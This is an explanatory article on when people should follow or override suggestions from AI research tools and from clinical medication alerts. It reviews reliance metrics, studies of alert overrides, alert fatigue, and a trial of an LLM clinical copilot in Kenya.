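# When human editors should override or defer to AI-suggested evidence

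## What does it mean to rely on a suggestion appropriately?

In AI-assisted decision-making, a computer system makes a suggestion and a person follows or overrides it. The suggestion may be a warning about a drug dose, a diagnosis, a passage from a document or a citation. People defer when they follow a suggestion even though they are unsure, have no view of their own or would have chosen differently. For more than twenty years, hospital software has checked prescriptions as doctors write them. More recently, AI systems have begun to search for evidence, attach sources to claims and pass the draft to a human editor. In both settings, reliance is appropriate when the person follows suggestions that are right and overrides those that are wrong.

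*Finding Fault With the Default Alert* (Baysari, 2013) describes a 33-year-old man with epilepsy whose doctors meant to send him home on 500 mg of phenytoin, an anti-seizure drug, once a day. The hospital's ordering software filled in "three times daily" by default, and the resident writing the prescription did not notice. The software then displayed an alert because the dose was much higher than normal, but the resident overrode it. The hospital pharmacy probably missed or overrode a similar alert, and the community pharmacy did not question the dose. The man took the drug for two days before his mother saw that he had trouble walking, but the harm was temporary.

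An editor might receive a report from an AI research tool that cites five sources for one claim. Even if all five links work and all five pages are on topic, the editor still has to decide which pages support the claim. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues tested 14 models on research questions in *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) and found that this situation is common. For the models from leading labs, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% of cited pages were on topic, but the pages supported the specific claim only 39% to 77% of the time. Newer models have since replaced these. The automatic checker also counted uncertain cases as failures, so the true rates may have been somewhat higher.

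Some of these failures are only partial. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced citation errors through three research tools in which several AI agents pass material to one another. In one tool, 84.7% of the errors in the final report arose with the agent that assembles it. Only about 31% of that agent's errors were inventions. The rest were citation mistakes, such as citing only one of the two sources a sentence draws on. A source that does not support a whole claim may still support part of it, in which case deleting the source is the wrong fix.

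"Override" also covers two different acts. The resident overrode the alert by leaving the prescription alone, but the editor overrides a suggestion by deleting the source, which otherwise stays in the draft. Inattention is therefore likely to make a doctor dismiss too many alerts and an editor keep too many sources.

### Four outcomes

A suggestion is either right or wrong, and the person either follows it or overrides it. That gives four outcomes.

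| | The person follows it | The person overrides it |
|---|---|---|
| **The suggestion is right** | Appropriate: the doctor corrects the dose; the editor keeps a source that supports the claim | Under-reliance: the doctor dismisses a sound alert; the editor deletes a source that supports the claim |
| **The suggestion is wrong** | An error, and over-reliance if the person would have judged correctly alone: the doctor changes a good prescription; the editor keeps a source that does not support the claim | Appropriate: the doctor dismisses an irrelevant alert; the editor deletes a bad source |

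Many studies count every case in the bottom-left cell, where an editor accepts a bad source, as over-reliance. The term is more informative when it covers only mistakes the AI caused. An editor who would have accepted the source anyway may not know the subject well enough. If the editor would have rejected the source but kept it because the AI proposed it, the mistake shows automation bias, the tendency to over-rely.

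The phenytoin case contains both kinds of error. The resident let the wrong default frequency through, even though the resident's own discharge note correctly listed it as once daily. If the default counts as a suggestion, that was over-reliance. Dismissing the dose alert a moment later was under-reliance.

Filling in the table requires a verdict on each suggestion from somewhere other than the person under study. This reference judgement can come from an expert panel, a later outcome or a laboratory test. With it, anyone can calculate two rates for an editor:

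- Retention rate = valid suggestions kept ÷ all valid suggestions
- Catch rate = invalid suggestions removed ÷ all invalid suggestions

The override rate is easier to collect than the retention and catch rates, but it cannot replace them. Suppose an AI system proposes 100 sources, of which 80 support their claims and 20 do not. Two editors each remove 20 sources, so both have an override rate of 20%. Editor A removes the 20 bad sources, which gives a retention rate of 100% and a catch rate of 100%. Editor B removes 20 good ones, which gives a retention rate of 75% and a catch rate of zero. Bad sources now make up 25% of Editor B's list, up from 20% in the AI's original. Removing 20 sources at random would, on average, have kept that share at 20%.

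The algebra shows why the override rate is so uninformative. If *v* is the share of suggestions that are valid, then:

Override rate = *v* × (1 − retention rate) + (1 − *v*) × catch rate

Knowing *v* still leaves one equation with two unknowns. A very high override rate is no easier to interpret. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) found that emergency doctors overrode 92.9% of 382 medication alerts and that 92.4% of their responses were appropriate, though the sample came from alerts that doctors often override.

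Separate rates also make experiments easier to interpret. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which written explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%, without measurably lowering the share of wrong advice that they overrode. A single override rate would have shown only that people overrode less. The paper still warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell correct advice from wrong advice.

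*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) turns the same distinction into a formal measure. It defines a person's reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from their own. It compares the person's actual score, *B*, with two ideal scores. *R* is the best expected score from choosing between the two answers case by case, given the information available. *R*ᵐ is the best expected score for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the person did, but in the cases where doing so is expected to help most. *R* − *R*ᵐ is the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely, and *R*ᵐ − *B* is the loss from following it in the wrong cases.

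For instance, two doctors might each disagree with an AI about 40 patients, where the AI is right about 20 and the doctor is right about the other 20. Each doctor switches to the AI's answer for 20 patients, but one switches for the 20 where the AI is right and the other for the 20 where it is wrong. Both have a reliance level of 50%, and they differ only in *R*ᵐ − *B*.

### Why the first judgement matters

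Retention and catch rates measure the quality of the final list but not the AI's contribution to it, because an editor who keeps a valid source may already have known about it. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) address this by asking people for an answer before showing them the AI's advice and letting them revise. They score the results on two dimensions, an approach that *Should I Follow AI-based Advice?* (2022) had proposed.

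The procedure yields three facts about each case: whether the first judgement was right, whether the advice was right, and whether the final answer was right. With 1 for right and 0 for wrong, in that order, the two measures are:

- Relative AI reliance = N(011) ÷ [N(011) + N(010)]
- Relative self-reliance = N(101) ÷ [N(101) + N(100)]

Among cases where the person's first judgement was wrong and the advice was right, relative AI reliance is the share in which the person switched to the right answer. N(011) is the number of those switches. Among cases where the first judgement was right and the advice was wrong, relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept that judgement. Both measures run from 0 to 1. Relative AI reliance below 1 is under-reliance, and relative self-reliance below 1 is over-reliance in the narrow sense.

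Neither measure can be calculated unless the person's first judgement is recorded before the advice appears. Without the first digit, which records that judgement, N(011), where the person corrected a wrong answer after seeing the advice, can't be distinguished from N(111), where the person was right from the start. Schemmer and colleagues exclude all cases in which the first judgement and the advice agree, because those cases don't show whether the person relied on the AI.

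*Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) argues that several popular measures capture only agreement, because they ignore the judgement a person makes before seeing the AI's advice. In the four medical studies it examines, which cover 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions, the clinicians' final decisions matched the AI's up to 81% of the time. But the paper's influence index, which compares agreement with the AI before and after the clinicians saw its advice, was at most 0.27, because much of the agreement already existed before they saw it.

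Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person saw 16 reviews, chosen so that the AI was right about half of them. Among people who saw only the AI's verdict, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%. This means they switched to the AI's answer in 29.6% of the cases where switching would help them and in 28.1% of those where it would hurt. They mostly kept their first answer whether the advice was right or wrong, which suggests that they could not recognise wrong advice, although the researchers took the 71.9% as a sign that they could. The gap was wider in a second group, who also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the AI. They switched in 38.9% of the cases where it would help and in about 31% of those where it would hurt.

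Each of these measures uses only a fraction of the cases, which, as Campagner and colleagues note, makes the estimates less certain. For example, an expert who is nearly always right without the AI will supply very few cases for estimating relative AI reliance.

Someone also has to record the first judgement, which is easier in some kinds of work than in others. A doctor writes an order before the alert appears, so the order can serve as the first judgement unless a default setting filled in part of it, as with the phenytoin. An editor who opens a draft with five sources already in place has not yet formed a view of them. Unless someone asks the editor to rate the sources beforehand, retention and catch rates are the best measures available.

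### Trust, and reasonable decisions that turn out wrong

Reliance is a behaviour, unlike trust, which is an attitude. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, and reliance as whether people act on that party's advice. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a client who does not trust a bank adviser but decides that taking the advice is still the best option. People also sometimes reject advice from an adviser they generally trust.

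In their hotel-review experiment, average trust in the AI was almost identical in the two groups, at 4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale, yet the group with highlights switched to correct advice noticeably more often. If editors say in a survey that they trust a citation tool, we still don't know how many of its bad citations they remove.

A decision that turned out right also differs from one that was reasonable at the time. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call reliance outcome-graded when the score depends on whether the AI proved correct, and strategy-graded when it depends on whether the AI was expected to do better than the person. Suppose someone who is right 60% of the time is unsure about a case and follows an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the AI happens to be wrong, the decision counts as inappropriate under outcome grading. Or suppose two loan applicants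 have identical files, the AI recommends both, and only one repays. Under outcome grading, following the AI was appropriate only for the applicant who repaid, although the lender had no way to tell the two apart.

Fok and Weld prefer strategy grading, which seems right for judging a person's conduct. They acknowledge that it does not guarantee good results, since people may misjudge their own accuracy relative to the AI's. It also matters what information the person bothered to use. If most dose alerts are irrelevant, dismissing one unread is reasonable given their past performance. But the resident could have compared the phenytoin alert with the discharge note, which had the right frequency. Similarly, an editor who deletes a source unopened because the tool is often wrong is relying on the tool's past performance, when reading the source would usually settle the question.

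Relying on an AI appropriately does not guarantee a good final result either. Fok and Weld imagine two people who classify images, one 80% accurate alone and the other 50%. Their AI assistant is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let both of them always tell when it is right. Both follow it in those cases and otherwise solve the problem themselves. Their reliance is almost faultless, but their accuracy rises only to 82% and 55%.

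### How inconsistently researchers measure reliance

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance objectively and found little consensus on how to measure it. Ten experiments compared the final decision with the advice, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view. Ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, and two took a "dominance" view, assessing whether the AI's influence on the person was helpful or harmful. Sixteen of the 22 reported plain accuracy, which cannot separate over-reliance from under-reliance. Thirteen reported over-reliance and only eight reported under-reliance, so the loss of good suggestions has received less attention.

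The three views give the same behaviour different names, as these four of the review's eight combinations show.

| First judgement | Advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Schemmer and colleagues | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
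| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |

In the second row, the person does exactly what the system's designers would want, but the result still counts as "over-reliance" under the dominance view. A reported five-point rise in over-reliance therefore means little until the reader knows which view the researchers took.

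Schemmer and colleagues define "appropriateness of reliance" as the pair of their two rates. Campagner and colleagues instead describe it as a single score, 1 when both rates are perfect and 0 otherwise, and then criticise it for taking only two values. Schemmer and colleagues use the shorter term "appropriate reliance" to mean complementarity, in which the person and the AI together do better than either does alone. The people in their own experiment did not achieve this.

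The choice of definition can also change what researchers think has gone wrong. Guo and colleagues point to studies in which people with AI help did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they followed the AI too little. Under the usual definition, most of the loss in the same studies comes from people accepting wrong advice, which suggests that they followed it too much. A designer would encourage people to defer more under the first account and to override more under the second.

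Raees and Papangelis also found that 20 of the 22 experiments used lay people or crowd workers, and that about a third used a simulated AI. In most of this research, tasks have a fixed right answer and people either accept or reject the AI's suggestion. The output of generative AI often can't be judged against a fixed answer. Retention rate, catch rate and the two measures of Schemmer and colleagues all treat a suggestion as either right or wrong, so they don't fit cases where an editor finds that a source supports only half of a sentence.

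## When clinicians override medication alerts, how often are they right?

In most studies of medication alerts, reviewers who checked the patients' records agreed with more than half of the overrides. However, the share varies widely by type of alert, and the wrong overrides account for much of the harm. Nearly all of this evidence concerns alerts that follow fixed rules, and clinicians may respond differently to advice from a language model.

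### How a prescribing alert works

A rule-based alert compares a new prescription with facts already in the patient's record. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) describes the software at 36 primary-care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. It had about 5,000 rules on pairs of drugs that interact and checked each new order against the patient's list of current drugs. For a life-threatening interaction, the prescriber had to stop one of the two drugs before continuing. For an interaction likely to cause serious injury, a warning interrupted the order, and the prescriber could cancel the order or override the warning. Warnings about milder interactions appeared without interrupting the order.

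To override an interrupting alert, the prescriber had to pick one of five reasons: "will monitor as recommended", "will adjust dose as recommended", the patient had already tolerated the combination, there was no reasonable alternative, or "other", with a box for an explanation.

*Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (Cho, Slight and colleagues, 2014) examined kidney alerts. The software uses the patient's age, weight and latest blood test to estimate how fast the kidneys clear creatinine, a waste product. If the estimate is below 50 millilitres a minute and the drug is risky, the software changes the default dose or offers a substitute.

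Allergy alerts compare the prescribed drug with the patient's recorded allergies, and they usually flag related drugs as well as exact matches. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, analysed all 101,492 allergy alerts that prescribers at one Alabama hospital received in 2023. The prescribed drug was the same as the one on the allergy list in only 9.7% of alerts. The rest appeared because the two drugs belonged to the same class or to a related group, as codeine and morphine do.

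### Why the type of alert matters

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies. Average override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%, and reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. The 29.4% figure comes from research on kidney alerts alone, and the 100% figure from research on outpatient allergy alerts alone.

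| Type of alert | Share of alerts overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 46–91% | 83–100% |
| Duplicate drug | 29–96% | 82–98% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56–96% | 0–84% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 12–88% |
| Patient's age | 2–87% | 14–57% |

These ranges come from the review's figures for individual studies, which sometimes differ from its summary. For example, the top of the interaction range is 95% in the summary, but no listed study exceeds 84%. The 0% comes from an intensive-care study of overrides that prescribers had marked "inaccurate warning".

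Much of the spread reflects how often each kind of alert matters to the patient. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, Bauer, Busse and colleagues (2025) had pharmacists check 647 alerts at a German university hospital, nearly all of which the software had rated severe. The pharmacists found that 82.7% had correct content, but only 105 (16%) were both correct and relevant to the patient. For instance, candesartan and spironolactone together can raise potassium to dangerous levels, but a warning about the pair is of little use if the patient's potassium is normal. Kidney alerts and duplicate alerts were relevant most often, while none of the allergy alerts were relevant.

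That helps explain why most allergy overrides are appropriate and many kidney overrides are not. A patient listed as allergic to morphine because it once caused nausea can often take another opioid safely. Failing kidneys, however, affect how the body handles a drug whatever the doctor intended. Duplicate alerts fit the explanation less well, since the German pharmacists often found them relevant, but most overrides of them were rated appropriate in the reviewed studies.

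A 2014 outpatient study by Nanji and colleagues, which Poly and colleagues include, suggests that prescribers often can't tell which alerts matter, since they overrode more relevant kinds about as often as less relevant ones. They overrode 77.4% of allergy alerts and 78.0% of kidney alerts, but reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate and only 12% of the kidney overrides.

Even for the same type of alert, the share of overrides that are appropriate can vary widely. In two intensive-care studies in the review, 27% and 87.5% of kidney alert overrides were appropriate. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) found that allergy overrides were the least appropriate of all in two Saudi hospitals. Reviewers approved of 62.2% of the overrides for one kind of allergy alert and 43.2% for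 another, although they looked at only 37 of each. A hospital therefore can't rely on another hospital's figures to decide which alerts to switch off.

### Why a high share of appropriate overrides can mislead

Most of these studies sample only alerts that prescribers overrode. We can use them to estimate what share of overrides were justified, but not the retention rate, because they leave out the valid alerts that prescribers followed.

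The Korean emergency-department study by Park and colleagues is more useful here because its reviewers judged both the alerts and the doctors' responses. Only 28 of the 382 alerts were relevant to the patient. Doctors followed 13 of those and overrode 15, a retention rate of 46%. They overrode at least 340 of the 354 irrelevant alerts, a catch rate of about 96%. Almost 96% of their overrides were appropriate, even though they overrode more than half of the relevant alerts.

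A doctor who overrode all 382 alerts without reading them would have been right 354 times, or 92.7% of the time, slightly better than the real doctors' 92.4%. When valid alerts are this rare, a high share of appropriate overrides is almost no evidence that anyone read the alerts. The retention rate is a rough estimate because it is based on only 28 relevant alerts.

### How much harm follows the wrong overrides

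In *Prospective evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support over-rides* (2018), Wong, Amato and colleagues studied overridden alerts about doses, allergies, interactions, age and kidney function in six intensive-care units at one institution from July 2016 to April 2017. Two reviewers independently assessed 2,448 overrides from 712 patient encounters and judged 81.6% appropriate.

The researchers also looked for adverse drug events, meaning harm caused by a medicine, and counted potential events along with definite ones. They found 16.5 events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. From those rates, the number of events in each group comes to roughly:

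- Appropriate: 1,998 overrides × 0.0274 ≈ 55 events
- Inappropriate: 450 overrides × 0.165 ≈ 74 events

The inappropriate overrides made up 18% of all overrides but accounted for about 74 of the 129 events (57%). A hospital that knew only that its doctors were right four times out of five could easily conclude that little needed fixing.

The difference is large and remained after statistical adjustment (odds ratio 6.14), but it doesn't prove that the overrides caused the events. Very sick patients need riskier drugs, which may give their doctors more chances to override wrongly, and they also suffer more complications. Reviewers who know that a patient came to harm may be quicker to call the override a mistake. The study also compares overrides only with each other, so it doesn't show how many events would have occurred if the doctors had followed the alerts.

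Poly and colleagues also report event rates by alert type. After kidney alerts, there were 30.8 events per 100 inappropriate overrides and none after appropriate ones. After dose alerts, there were 17.6 events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 11.1 per 100 appropriate ones. Events were fairly common after dose overrides even when the reviewers thought the doctor had been right, perhaps because some patients need a high dose despite the risk.

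Wong and colleagues recommend suppressing the alerts that doctors appropriately override. That would remove most of the interruptions, but the software would have to identify those alerts in advance, and the reviewers could identify them only by reading each patient's record.

### Are the people who override most the worst judges?

Cho and colleagues looked at 4,120 kidney alerts from the same Harvard-affiliated practices between 2009 and 2011. Prescribers overrode 78.2% of them. Among prescribers who had received more than 20 alerts, the 25 who overrode most often overrode 95.0% of theirs, compared with 78.9% for the rest.

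The reviewers examined 289 overrides and judged only 85 (29.4%) appropriate. In most of these, the patient's kidney function had dipped temporarily or was close to the cut-off. The share of appropriate overrides was similar for heavy overriders (28.4%) and the others (31.6%). But because heavy overriders overrode more alerts, they made about 68 inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts, compared with about 54 in the other group.

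The paper recommends focusing on the prescribers who override most often, which is practical because 40 people received almost half of the kidney alerts. But prescribers who overrode less often were also wrong in more than two-thirds of their overrides, so retraining only the heaviest overriders would not fix most of the problem.

The kind of prescription made a bigger difference. Reviewers approved of 72 of the 201 overrides that doctors and nurse practitioners made for renewals, but only 2 of the 43 they made for new prescriptions. When a patient has taken a drug for years, there is at least some evidence of how well they tolerate it. Doctors who overrode less and those who overrode most generally had similar rates of appropriate overrides, but for metformin, a diabetes drug, the rates were 53.9% and 20.8%, respectively.

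### How reviewers decide who was right

It is seldom obvious whether an override was right, so researchers usually ask a panel to judge. Cho and colleagues had six clinicians draft criteria from clinical guidelines. The criteria covered the trend in kidney function over six months, evidence in the record for the prescriber's stated reason, and whether the prescriber had tried a substitute or started with a low dose. The group revised the criteria until its members agreed on more than 90% of 50 test cases. Then a researcher and a physician reviewed the study sample, and a third person settled disagreements.

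Researchers usually report agreement between reviewers as kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Cho and colleagues reached 0.93, and the studies in the review by Poly and colleagues ranged from 0.79 to 0.97. Such values show that two people who share a set of criteria apply them in the same way, but not that the criteria are right. A panel that rewrites its criteria until everyone agrees should expect a high kappa.

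Two studies of interaction alerts reached very different results. Slight and colleagues reviewed 496 overrides, eight from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, and judged 68.2% appropriate, with a kappa of 0.84. The Nanji study of 2014 found only 12% of interaction overrides appropriate, with a kappa of 0.89. The two samples probably came from the same pool, because both studies covered outpatients from 2009 to 2011, several of the same people worked on both, and in each the prescribers had overridden 60.2% of interaction alerts. The first study's figure was far higher even though sampling heavy overriders might be expected to lower it. The most likely explanation is that the panels used different criteria.

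The answer may depend partly on what counts as appropriate. The panel in the first study counted any override of a dangerous combination, such as sildenafil with nitroglycerin, as inappropriate. The researchers then read the records of the other 338 overrides to check whether prescribers had done what their chosen reason for overriding the alert implied, and in 214 cases they had. Counting only those 214 lowers the share of appropriate overrides from 68.2% to 43.1%.

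Low kappas can also be misleading. Park and colleagues reported a kappa of only 0.28 for the appropriateness of doctors' responses, but kappa tends to be low when nearly every case falls into one category. If two reviewers each approved 92% of responses, they would agree 85% of the time by chance. Even if they agreed on 90%, kappa would be only about 0.32.

In the intensive-care study, patients did worse, as measured by event rates, after the overrides that the reviewers rejected. This is better evidence for a panel's verdicts than agreement between reviewers, which alone can't show whether the verdicts are related to patient outcomes.

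### "Will monitor" and other reasons

Hospitals can count the reasons prescribers give for overriding alerts without reading any records, but these reasons are a limited guide to whether the overrides were right. In *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) collected reasons from ten American sites, where prescribers overrode 91% of the 3.1 million interaction alerts they received in 2016. Each site offered between 3 and 100 reasons, for a total of 177. Most often, in about 40% of the reasons given, prescribers said they would monitor the patient or take precautions.

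Prescribers who override an alert by promising to monitor the patient can easily forget to do it. In the primary-care study, Slight and colleagues checked 121 otherwise appropriate overrides in which the prescriber had said "will monitor as recommended". They looked for the right test within a set period, such as three days for methotrexate or two weeks for digoxin, and found it in only 43 cases (35.5%). Most of the ten American sites also required the prescriber to leave the alert and order the test separately, which makes an omission more likely.

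Other recorded reasons make no sense for the alert. Wright and colleagues counted almost 85,000 overrides of interaction alerts where the recorded reason had nothing to do with interactions, such as "patient is NOT pregnant". Seven of the ten sites offered such reasons, often because they used one list for every type of alert. In the Saudi hospitals, prescribers gave no reason for 37.7% of 4.2 million overrides, and 68% of the free-text explanations were meaningless strings of letters.

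The 2023 data from Alabama look much the same. The most common reason for overriding an allergy alert was "Interaction noted, will take precautions", a reason meant for a different kind of alert. Doctors told Masud and colleagues informally that they often expect a false alarm and pick the default reason. Hospitals can still search these records for faulty rules, but a recorded reason alone is poor evidence that an override was sound.

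A doctor's first response to an alert may not be their final decision. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined alerts that recommended blood-pressure drugs for people with kidney disease. Doctors overrode more than half of the alerts, mostly because they meant to repeat the measurement, check the record or talk to the patient first. When they accepted the alert's pre-filled order, they signed it only about a third of the time.

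### Alert fatigue

The usual explanation for inappropriate overrides is alert fatigue, in which people who see too many irrelevant warnings stop paying attention and dismiss the important ones too. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a large health system where interrupting alerts appeared 53,106 times a month on inpatient wards and took up about 71 hours of staff time. Staff spent an average of just under five seconds on each alert, which is hardly enough time to check a patient's record.

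Alert fatigue is a plausible explanation for overrides, but researchers rarely measure it. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found that only one reported its measure of fatigue, which was the number of alerts. Ten reported override rates, but only three reported how many overrides were appropriate. A rising override rate could mean that doctors are tired, or that the hospital has added useless alerts that doctors are right to ignore.

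Ray and colleagues propose a stricter test for alert fatigue. The share of appropriate responses must fall below an earlier baseline and stay there, after allowing for other causes. Nobody has validated this test yet. A panel would have to judge samples of alerts repeatedly under the same criteria, and a hospital that has had alerts for twenty years may have no baseline from before the fatigue set in.

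If fatigue explains overrides, prescribers should override all kinds of alert at similar rates. In the Nanji study, they overrode 28.6% of duplicate alerts and 85.0% of alerts suggesting a cheaper or preferred drug. This difference suggests that misjudgement or poorly designed alerts contribute as well as fatigue. The Alabama data fit the fatigue explanation better, since prescribers overrode 98.9% of all allergy alerts and 98.5% of those where the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening.

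Even there, habit is only one possible explanation. In 70% of the Alabama alerts, the patient had already received the drug, and in 52% they had received it after the allergy was recorded. Masud and colleagues think hospitals could safely suppress these alerts. But a past dose doesn't prove tolerance, because it may have caused the reaction or may have been given after a similarly careless override. Poly and colleagues describe a patient with a recorded reaction to the antibiotic vancomycin who developed a rash after a doctor overrode the alert because the patient had "tolerated" the drug before.

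Prescribers do seem to override a smaller share of alerts when the alerts are fewer and more specific. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Prescribers overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, or 37%, and the yearly rate stayed between 34% and 40% from 2020 to 2024. They overrode 60% of the alerts when the patient had taken such a painkiller before and about 4% when the patient had not. These figures don't measure whether the overrides were right.

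Reducing false alarms is unlikely to eliminate inappropriate overrides. The alerts in the Boston primary-care software had already been pruned for years, and prescribers followed 40% of its interaction alerts, yet almost a third of the overrides that Slight and colleagues sampled were inappropriate.

### Alerts that prescribers cannot dismiss

If clinicians dismiss important alerts, a hospital can use a hard stop, which blocks the order until the prescriber changes it or gets an exception. Penn Medicine describes a randomised trial of a nearly hard stop for orders that combined warfarin, a blood thinner, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a combination that can increase the risk of bleeding. The desired response, not reordering the drug within ten minutes of the alert, made up 57.2% of clinicians' responses in the hard-stop group and 13.5% in the control group.

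The university's review board ended the trial after six months. Four patients in the hard-stop group had not received one of the two drugs when they needed it, although none came to harm. The trial's measure of success could not detect this problem, because giving up on a necessary drug counted as a desired response.

A blocking alert can also cause harm when the prescriber intends to override it. At an English hospital, one alert appeared with every drug order until someone assessed the patient's risk of blood clots or pressed an override button and gave a reason. In *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, a prescriber recalls entering a long list of drugs and forgetting to press the button for one of them, a potassium replacement. It went unprescribed until a colleague asked about it. Unlike an ordinary alert, this one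 blocked a prescription the patient needed when the prescriber overlooked it.

Hospitals can also improve the alerts and leave the decision with the doctor. *The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care* (2024) reports a trial in nine Dutch intensive-care units, which switched at different times to drug-interaction alerts chosen for their relevance to intensive-care patients. Patients received 12% fewer high-risk drug combinations after the switch.

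Alerts that prescribers mostly override can therefore still be worth having. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies, 58 of which found that alerts improved prescribing. The evidence is weaker than that total suggests, because only eight of the 13 randomised trials found an improvement, compared with 50 of the 56 studies with weaker designs. Only about ten studies measured patient outcomes, and seven of those found a benefit.

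## Can clinicians tell good language-model advice from bad?

Clinicians can tell good language-model advice from bad to some extent, but not very well. In the studies so far, they rejected a good deal of sound advice and followed some that was wrong. A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, reads the clinician's notes and writes advice for each patient. Unlike a rule-based alert, it can comment on almost any part of a consultation, but nobody can list its mistakes in advance.

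### Getting clinicians to act on red alerts

Most patients at Penda Health, a chain of primary-care clinics in Nairobi, see clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a supervised internship. In February 2024, Penda gave these officers a tool called AI Consult, which commented on a visit when the clinician pressed a button. Clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits. Penda's quality team reviewed 100 of the tool's responses, rated 85 of them at least four out of five, and found none unsafe. The team also noticed that clinicians had ignored correct advice in many cases.

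Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied a second version that runs automatically. When a clinician finishes a field such as "diagnosis" or "medications" and moves on, the software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action:

- Green means no concerns.
- Yellow means moderate concerns, and the clinician can choose whether to open the comment.
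- Red means a safety-critical problem. The clinician has to acknowledge a pop-up before continuing but can still leave the decision unchanged.

OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a clinician who had diagnosed tonsillitis in a patient whose blood test also showed anaemia. AI Consult flagged the low haemoglobin, and the clinician added iron-deficiency anaemia to the diagnoses.

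The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly chose half of the clinicians at each clinic to use AI Consult. For the other half, the software still sent their notes to the model and stored its responses, but didn't display them.

Silent running is useful because clinicians fix many problems without help. For instance, a clinician might enter a missing temperature a minute later anyway, and an alert about it would wrongly seem to have prompted the fix. The silent alerts show how often red turns to yellow or green when nobody sees the advice. This provides a baseline for a group of clinicians, roughly as recording a first judgement does for one person.

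Penda used these data to track the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the tool's last response was red in at least one category. At first the rate was 35–40% in both groups, so showing the alerts made little difference. The tool was often slow, and OpenAI reports that many clinicians did not realise how important the red alerts were.

Penda reviewed the red alerts, judged them generally sound and began coaching its clinicians in March. Selected colleagues at each clinic gave weekly feedback, and managers discussed real cases in which a red alert had improved care. Each clinician also received their own left-in-red rate and rank among their peers. Some had been writing their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, so Penda asked them to write during the visit. The left-in-red rate fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed near 40% in the silent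 group.

Clinicians with the tool also began to trigger fewer red alerts. The share of their visits with a red first response fell from 45% to 35%, while the silent group's share stayed at 45–50%. Clinicians with the tool may have learned to avoid common mistakes, or they may have learned what to write to avoid alerts. The effect was weakest among those who ignored the most alerts, and their red-alert rates rose again towards the end.

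Like an override rate, the left-in-red rate is a flawed target because it counts sensible overrides as failures. One clinician complained that the tool flagged injections in red even when the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. Switching to tablets to clear that alert would have lowered the rate but made the treatment worse.

Korom and colleagues checked the colours against the judgments of independent physicians, who reviewed the notes from a sample of visits for errors.

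| Category | Error rate if left in red | Left in yellow | Left in green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Tests | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

The colours were informative about diagnosis and treatment but not about tests. Even for diagnosis, the physicians found no error in more than half of the visits left in red, so many of those overrides may have been reasonable.

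### Better notes, but no clear benefit to patients

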